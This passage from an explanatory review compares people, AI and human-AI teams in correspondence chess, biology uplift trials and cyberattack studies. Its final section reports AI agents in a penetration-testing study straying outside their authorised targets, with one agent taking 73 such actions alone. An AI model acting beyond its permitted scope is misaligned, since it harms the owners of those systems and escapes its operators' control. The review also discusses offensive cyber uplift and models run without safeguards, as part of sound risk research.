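Sceptics think the results mostly reflect hardware, patience and clerical errors. Edwards's account partly supports them. He used two servers that could together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he thinks Russian players did badly in a team event mainly because sanctions cut them off from powerful computers. In some of his games with Black, he let the computer find the draw. One critic in an online discussion claimed that neither of his wins in the final came from better play, because one opponent had entered the wrong move and the other had withdrawn.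 If so, those wins don't show whether planning helped.

In *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine*, a forum discussion started by Chessqueen (2021), participants disagreed widely about how a champion with an engine would score against the same engine alone. One estimated that the champion would take 65% of the points, though perhaps only if the lone engine had a poor opening book or none. Another predicted 100 draws in 100 games.

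A match could test this by having a champion's team play an engine playing without human help, with the same software, computing power and time for both sides. The organisers would have to decide whether to give the engine a library of prepared openings. The library would let the engine benefit from earlier human work, much as GPT-4 benefited from the researchers' prompts in the medical trials, but without it the match would partly measure the value of the library. The organisers could also have the engine play a copy of itself to find out how many draws to expect.

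At the draw rate of the 2022 final, even a team that won every decisive game would need about 200 games to rule out luck. One champion playing 16 games every two years would take about 25 years to play that many, but a dozen champions could do it in about two years. Starting games from unbalanced positions would produce more wins but remove the opening research that players consider one of their main contributions.

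The closest precedent is a 2005 correspondence match in which Nickel won two games against Hydra and drew a third. The match was far too short to be conclusive, and the engine is long obsolete. In 2021, the forum participants were still treating a modern match as hypothetical. Edwards dismissed the idea that someone could draw against correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop. "Let them prove it," he wrote in 2023, which suggests that nobody had settled the question by then.

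Chess shows that a team's real advantage over machines can later disappear. Teams eliminated the strongest chess computer in 2005, led engines by a modest margin in 2014 and had no measurable lead by 2017. The tournaments differed in their rules, hardware and entrants, so they do not give a precise rate of decline. A result such as "teams beat machines" is incomplete without the year and the machine. The best teams did not fall far behind once the engines caught up, perhaps because experienced operators knew when to play the engine's move.

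## Biology on a computer: novices with AI against AI alone

The strongest chess teams knew the game well and had years of practice with their engines, but novices in uplift trials have neither advantage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had AI and some did not, and the researchers also ran AI models alone on the same tests. "Dual-use" describes knowledge that could serve either medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means done on a computer. Few uplift studies score all three conditions, so this one gives unusually direct evidence on whether novices using a model do worse than the model alone.

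### Who took part and what they did

Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies training data for them, collaborated on the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. The study used eight sets of questions, most of which SecureBio wrote.

Ten of the participants came from fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six of the sets, with 90 minutes to six hours allowed per question. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the same people supplied both scores. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. The tasks were three coding exercises of up to five hours each and a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours.

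Participants with AI could use several models and compare their answers. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all leading models in 2025. They could also use Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The researchers added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study. The control group had ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

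For four of the sets there were also scores from experts, who worked without AI or help from colleagues.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That number is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

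odds = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The ratio of the two accuracies, U, is about 3.5.

U and the odds ratio are fairly close here only because both groups got most questions wrong. The same odds ratio would mean something quite different on an easier test:

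| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | U |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 73% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

A gain of about 3.5 times is still very large compared with the medical trials, where U never exceeded 1.20. The confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a U between roughly 2.4 and 5.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

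The raw scores on individual sets were mostly higher than the adjusted averages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, novices got 5.1% of questions right without AI and 27.7% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they got 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. These scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Novices with AI also did better on a more lenient measure, which counts the changes needed to turn a participant's answer into the right one.

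Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the 13-hour virology exercise, where they scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that exercise received the main research paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the AI's advantage, because the hard part would otherwise have been finding and understanding the literature.

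Novices with AI also outscored the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including virology (27.7% against 22.2%) and human pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts scored higher on molecular biology (32.5% against 25.3%). But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes in the virology, human pathogens and molecular biology tests. With equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices on more of the tests.

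### The novices against the models

For four of the sets, the paper's text gives scores that allow a comparison between assisted novices and AI alone. The last column equals S as long as the AI did better than novices without AI:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Type of AI-alone score | Team / AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | Apparently the best model | 0.51 |
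| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% | Apparently the best model | 0.70 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% | Average of the models | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% | Best model | 1.32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% | Average of the models | 2.60 |

On molecular biology, someone who copied every answer from the best model would have scored almost twice as high as the novices did. The gap on LAB-Bench is smaller, but still large compared with the gap in the trials where doctors used GPT-4.

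The comparison depends a good deal on whether the AI-alone score is the best model's or the average across models. The average is the score a novice could expect from picking a model at random and copying its answers. The best score is a stricter standard that slightly favours the AI, because the researchers know which model came first only after marking the answers. On human pathogens, the novices matched the average model almost exactly. Unless every model scored the same, the best one scored above 41.1%, and S measured against it would be below 1.

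Humanity's Last Exam is the only test on which novices with AI clearly beat AI alone, and that result is fragile. The set had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% means five right answers. With two fewer, the novices would have scored 16.7%, below the best model, and those two could have come from the web. A few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. They found fewer LAB-Bench questions online, so they continued with that test and asked participants not to look at the answers.

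The researchers explain the win differently, suggesting that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. That would fit the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions. But the paper's summary of the tests lists the exam questions as multiple choice, and one participant's notes discuss the answer options. The leaked questions and the small sample are simpler explanations.

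### Why the novices fell short

Zhang and colleagues think the novices did not get the best results they could from the models. In their notes on the work, 83% of participants described checking what a model had told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when they compared answers. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. This looks like under-reliance, as with the fake hotel reviews.

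The confidence ratings of novices with AI suggest that they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident people in the control group were right about 35% of the time, so AI improved novices' judgement of their own answers, but not enough to make it reliable.

Still, the researchers didn't assign anyone to defer or double-check, so the link between deference and better scores may not be causal. People may defer more on questions where the models agree, which are probably also the questions the models get right. Checking may also have helped at times. In the researchers' analysis, which used language models to classify the notes, participants with AI were more likely to report finding and fixing a serious mistake. The classification covers only what people chose to write down, which may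 differ from what they did.

The notes also suggest that participants sometimes asked poor questions. One person working on Humanity's Last Exam noticed that a model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the answer options, and complained that the model looked for the best option when the task was to find all the correct ones. Another wrote that the models had no internet access, even though Deep Research was available and could search the web. Participants used Deep Research in only 37.5% of tasks.

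In the AI-alone runs, software gave the model the complete question, every option and an instruction to select all the correct statements. Part of the gap therefore comes from how people passed the problem to the AI, as in the first GPT-4 trial in medicine. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, because only about one in ten participants with AI reported any trouble with them.

Scale AI concludes in its own account of the study that risk depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model's ability. That is a fair reading for assisted misuse, but it applies less to a person who hands the model the whole question, as the software did in the AI-alone runs.

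Novices with AI seemed to benefit from more time. On most of the sets, their scores rose over a session, while the control group's barely changed. Some participants, though new to biology, had experience testing language models or writing prompts. People new to both biology and AI might have fallen further behind the models.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

All the novice scores in the table come from the same ten people, so one or two who were unusually trusting or suspicious of AI could have shifted the scores noticeably. Most were also staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than someone with a goal of their own.

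For the tests in the table, each model working alone answered in one attempt, with no research tools and no chance to check its work against another model. The novices could consult several models and search the web for an hour or more. A fairer test of AI alone would give it the same resources, which would probably raise its score and lower S.

The multiple-choice format, by contrast, may make a model's lead over novices larger than it would be on open-ended work. A multiple-choice question contains everything the model needs, written out by an expert, and a short list of possible answers. Someone planning a real project has to work out which questions to ask, and a person working with the model could help by noticing that the plan has gone wrong.

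The 13-hour exercise was more open-ended, and there the models did have web access and other tools. But its AI-alone score is hard to interpret. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The models did not receive the research paper that the novices had. The novices' instructions mistakenly left out a requirement worth three of the ten points in one part, so the researchers marked people and models by different rules. The result still has some use, but it cannot give a reliable value of S.

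The coding exercises give a better idea of what an AI can do as an agent. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on these exercises ten times each, with suitable software tools. They compared the models with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. Excluding refused attempts, every model beat the median biologist on every exercise it attempted.

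One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to the same generation as the models in the novice study. Its scores can be set beside those of the novices on two of the three exercises:

| Exercise | Novices alone | Novices with AI | Biologists without AI | Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A design exercise | 16.7% | 77.8% | 33% | 96% |
| The hardest exercise | 0% | 0% | 22% | 39% |

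In the first row, AI made novices more than four times as successful, but they still scored below the agent. The second row is more worrying for anyone who relies on two-arm trials. Both groups of novices failed completely, so U is undefined. A trial with only those groups would suggest that the task was out of reach, even though an agent from the same period could do part of it.

The comparison is only approximate, because the exercises may not have been marked the same way in the two papers, and Liu and colleagues gave partial credit. The biologists' scores probably also understate their skill. Some made programming errors, and an expert would normally do the design exercise with specialised software or by hand, not in code. The agents' lead over the biologists is partly due to the requirement to do everything in code.

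### Newer models working alone

Models have improved considerably since the novice study. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone on several of the same tests:

| Test | Experts | Novices with 2025 models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% |

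GPT-5.5 outscored every individual expert on these three tests. Two months later, SecureBio announced a public record of its results and said that leading models had overtaken its expert baselines. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists scores of about 54% on virology and 60% on molecular biology. In the newest results, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on virology, compared with 21.6% for experts, but did worse than an earlier model on molecular biology. The 61% excludes questions that the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge of virology, not how much of that knowledge an ordinary user would get.

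None of these tests included novices using the new models, so they cannot show whether S has risen or fallen. Novices would presumably score higher with GPT-6.2 Astra than they did with the models of 2025, but they would need to more than double their 27.7% on virology to match the model's own score. The comparison with 2025 is also inexact, because Zhang and colleagues used 60 virology questions and SecureBio used the full set of 322.

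SecureBio's specialists also held long technical conversations with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards. They found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. A model can therefore outscore every expert on a set of questions and still need an expert's input during a longer project. High scores on computer-based tests also do not guarantee success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, found that access to AI did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks.

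## Biology in the laboratory: novices who must use their hands

A novice who gets a correct answer about a biology experiment from a model still has to carry out the experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the physical work. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology.

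### Eight weeks at the bench

The organisers recruited 153 people around Boston who had done at most two weeks of comparable laboratory work. Four in five were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study.

Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The organisers then randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests, so such filters cannot explain a weak result. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices. Only four people in that group later reported using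 AI, and excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The fifth was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, in a sample. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training, but otherwise were told only the goal of each task. They had to find methods and choose materials themselves, and could try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

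| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The organisers chose the last row as their main result before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which gives a U of 0.79. This does not show that AI made people worse at the tasks, because U would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI group had finished.

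### What the trial rules out

The 95% confidence interval for U runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in the completion rate. But the interval is consistent with AI having doubled or halved the rate. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Experts had expected AI to help more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virology experts were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

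The trial contradicts the forecast of 27%, because four completions among 77 people would be almost impossible if that were the true rate. But the forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a U of 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval. So the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies the chance of success.

The strongest sign of a benefit for a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). That narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and one near miss is less surprising because the organisers tested several tasks. However, people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.025). Comparing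 only those who kept attending loses some of the protection of random assignment, though similar numbers dropped out of each group.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related and that some participants are more able than others, so a small gain that recurs across tasks counts as evidence even when no single task is convincing. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that this interval contains the true value. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The probability that AI helps at all on a typical task is about 86%, which makes a modest benefit more likely than none. The researchers added this analysis because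 so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last one in molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because someone who starts a task sooner tends to be ahead at every later step. Under a model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI users might have finished more of the tasks if they had had more than eight weeks, but the trial could not test that.

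### Why there is no AI-alone score

Doctors and forecasters worked with models that could produce a complete answer by themselves, and the person mainly decided how much of that answer to keep. In a laboratory the person is necessary, because a language model cannot handle a flask of cells and would score zero alone on any of these tasks. The synergy formula then compares the team's score only with the human-alone score, so S equals U and adds no information.

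A low U in the laboratory could therefore mean that the AI gave bad advice, that people asked for advice poorly or applied good advice badly, or that they understood the advice but lacked the manual skill to follow it. It does not mean that people held back an AI that could have done the job without them.

For molecular cloning, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND helps to separate these explanations. Participants do part of this task on a computer, deciding which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks in November 2026 and found that many AI users who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Hong and colleagues' records had suggested that AI users rarely failed at the computer stage, since 56 of the 60 who requested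 materials had asked for the right ones.

Of the 77 people with AI, 17 never requested any materials. Another 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 completed the task and 17 did not. So more people failed because of a bad plan than because they could not carry out a workable one.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have finished if all of them had had such a plan. That is 32% of the AI group, twice the actual figure and well above the control group's 18%. This is an optimistic estimate, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

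In the conversations, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at this stage and coped poorly with badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The model in the diagnosis trial outperformed the doctors, but here the model was often wrong and the novices lacked the knowledge to notice. To the extent that they followed its bad advice, they relied on it too much.

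### Two readings of a small effect

One reading is that tests on a computer overstate the danger. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI multiplied novices' odds of answering a biology question correctly by 4.16. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts that study with the laboratory trial and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. Writing feasible instructions is also easier to improve than following them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

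One reason for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions, so nobody has to work out what to ask. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

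The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the results into a complete project. Without these advantages, a novice would have more opportunities to fail.

The trial may instead understate what a skilled user or a later model could achieve. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues this in a post for METR, which evaluates AI models. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of a failed experiment.

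That figure shows that many people didn't use a feature, but not that it would have helped them. People who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Heavier users may also have been more determined, so we can't tell from either result what better use of the models would achieve.

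Righetti writes that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and that it settled part of a long dispute about what novices can do unaided. He worries that it went out of date quickly, since four new leading models appeared while it was running, and he proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as building a major biology benchmark, but he considers a shortage of people able to run these trials a bigger obstacle than money.

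Part of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down and usually learned through practice. If biology depends heavily on such skills, better advice will not help novices much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this idea combines basic skills with the very different skill of diagnosing failures. They estimate that novices can learn basic techniques in days or weeks and a whole procedure in weeks or months, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

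The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the control group mastered cell culture without a teacher or AI, although the organisers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only 12% of the control group and 18% of the AI group managed virus production, so basic skills were not enough for most people to complete the sequence in eight weeks. It is still unclear how many of those failures came from poor technique rather than poor decisions.

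For 2025 models and ordinary novices, the trial is better evidence than any benchmark, and it points to a modest effect. The reanalysis gives a reason to expect newer models to help more, at least with the planning parts of a task. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only slow change. After they learned the trial's result, their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis appeared.

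They also thought a much larger effect would matter. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk, which suggests that they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

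### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment produced a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

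On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. This gives a U of 3, but a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about one time in four if AI made no difference. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded. That makes four out of five with AI and two out of five without, although the paper gives the control group's total as three.

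Experts also briefly helped participants who were stuck. This is sensible in a pilot, which is meant to find where people run into trouble, but it makes both groups' scores a poor guide to what novices can do unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small to establish an effect.

Their observations of how people used the AI are more informative. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, and most people found it distracting and went back to written instructions. The o1 model largely avoided this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A benchmark that grades only correctness would not measure that delay.

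### Robots and hired hands

If physical work limits what an AI agent can do in biology, a robot might remove the limit. Laboratories already use liquid-handling robots, which move small, exact amounts of liquid between containers by following a computer program. One ABC-Bench exercise was to write such a program, and Liu and colleagues also tested programs on a real robot.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot through a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, sent it photographs of the robot's work surface and told it what each container held. The model calculated the amounts and wrote the program. When the program would not start, the person passed on the error message without suggesting a correction, and the model usually fixed the fault on the next attempt. All three runs produced correctly assembled DNA.

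In this experiment the model made most of the decisions and the person observed and did the manual work, whereas in the Active Site trial a novice made the decisions and asked a model for advice. The result did not depend on the person's judgement about biology, so the work was closer to agentic than to assisted. But the experiment covered a single step, which requires a robot well suited to it, and people prepared the materials beforehand and checked the product afterwards.

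General-purpose robots are less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into the movements of a robot arm. Its developers tested it mostly in simulation and tried four benchtop tasks on a real robot. They write that a person still has to do the pipetting for now, and that their results fall well short of a system anyone would trust with an actual experiment, where equipment drifts out of adjustment, materials vary and samples become contaminated.

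Besides lacking hands, AI agents have trouble deciding what to try next when an experiment fails or gives unclear results, as often happens. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, tests this with 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. Each agent received the records up to the point where the scientists had made a decision, then had to choose the next step itself. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

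One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, which Reilly and colleagues take as a sign that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. If so, an experienced scientist might help an agent a good deal by pointing it in the right direction, as correspondence players did with chess engines. The scores may understate the agents' ability, because the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, and another choice could have been just as good.

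Some laboratories already connect a model to automated equipment so that it can choose experiments and learn from the results. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a security nonprofit's survey of developments, lists an OpenAI paper on a laboratory in which GPT-5 was used to try to lower the cost of producing proteins. Such a system needs expensive equipment and people to build and maintain it, so it is more realistic for a well-funded organisation than for a lone novice.

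A person without a robot could instead pay a company to do the physical work. Specialist companies already do parts of ordinary biology projects, and participants in the Active Site trial could have a company sequence the DNA they had made. An agent that could order such services could get some laboratory work done through correspondence and payments. Neither the Active Site trial nor the robot experiment tested how much of a project an agent could complete this way. Contractors would bring the practical skill that novices lack, but they could also question or refuse a suspicious order.

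## Cyberattacks: assisted attackers and agents that act alone

Unlike a laboratory experiment, an attack on a computer network can take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent that can run commands can attempt the whole attack. Researchers can therefore score the AI alone on a complete attack, and an attacker can either ask an AI for advice or have it carry out the attack.

### The RAND trial

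A RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues shows how much 2025 models helped people with limited skills. Between September 2025 and January 2026, novices and people with a more technical background attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors prove they have broken into a system by retrieving hidden data, the "flag". The challenges made up three complete attacks on practice systems. The group with AI could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

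On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. But the estimated effects on completing a whole attack were generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero, probably in part because the groups were small. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 40 novices would have had AI and about 40 would not. A rise from 30% to 48% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 39 points, which includes zero.

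Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both. If they are right, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks even where it does little to help those who would have tried anyway.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences could be due to chance. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, those people would lower the average speed of the AI group and hide part of the benefit.

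Refusals also held participants back. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The cyber trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and its results are weaker evidence of what people could do with a model that never refused. Refusals were a much smaller problem in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues.

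### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use for the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

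Participants in the trial had eight hours, and they almost never succeeded on the harder challenges even with AI. Dividing their results by the agent's would give an S close to zero, which would be misleading because the agent ran on newer models and could run commands itself, while the participants had chatbots and had to carry out the advice. Nobody can tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed. To find out, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents or give the 2026 agent to a new group of novices. The agent's successes were also not all independent, because one model built on progress that a different model had made on the same target.

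Still, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve challenges that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial. They published this on 25 June 2026, four weeks after RAND published the trial. The trial is still a sound description of what the participants could do with 2025 chatbots, but it was already out of date as a guide to current risk when it was published.

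A company can block an attacker's access to its closed models, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's shorter tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

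### People, an agent and both together

To calculate S properly, researchers need all three conditions on one task with one model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Beyond Automation*, a study of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Forty people took part, matched in pairs mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, while the other worked without AI.

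Everyone had eight hours in an identical copy of a practice network. Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person, under the same limits.

| Measure | People alone | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 | 2.73 | 0.70 |
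| Share who reached the internal network | 15% | 65% | 0% | 4.33 | 4.33 |

AI more than doubled people's average points, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the assisted people still earned fewer points than the agent.

The last row shows the opposite result. The practice network had an internal part behind an outer part that faced the internet. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The agent found 22 weaknesses but never got that far. Reaching the internal network is probably the more relevant measure for misuse, since an attacker who wants an organisation's data usually has to get inside. Whether people held the AI back or helped it therefore depends on how success is measured.

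A single run of the agent is very weak evidence for either conclusion. An agent with the same 65% chance of getting inside as the assisted people would still fail a single attempt about a third of the time. The S of 0.87 is also unreliable, because a second run could easily have scored 50 or 100 points instead of 76.

The session records give a plausible account of what people added. The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times, an average of about 57 times each. The AI carried on with what it was doing after about two-thirds of the interventions, but switched to a different line of attack after 31%. Working alone, the agent kept exploring one system and got no further. When one participant's AI stalled on that same system, the participant told it to go back to another system, and it then made progress inside the network.

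People also decided when to give up. One AI reported that it had run out of options, but its user told it to keep looking, and it eventually got inside. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

Working with the same AI also made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 assisted participants who got inside, 12 entered at the same point. Two people without AI used a route that no assisted participant managed to exploit, and someone working without AI earned the highest score, 158 points.

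The AI also often strayed outside the agreed targets. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI took at least one action against a system they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The agent working alone took 73 such actions. Assisted people averaged about 25 each, which suggests that supervision may have helped, but four participants took more than the agent did. A company that runs an agent on its own network would care about these limits, though a criminal would not.

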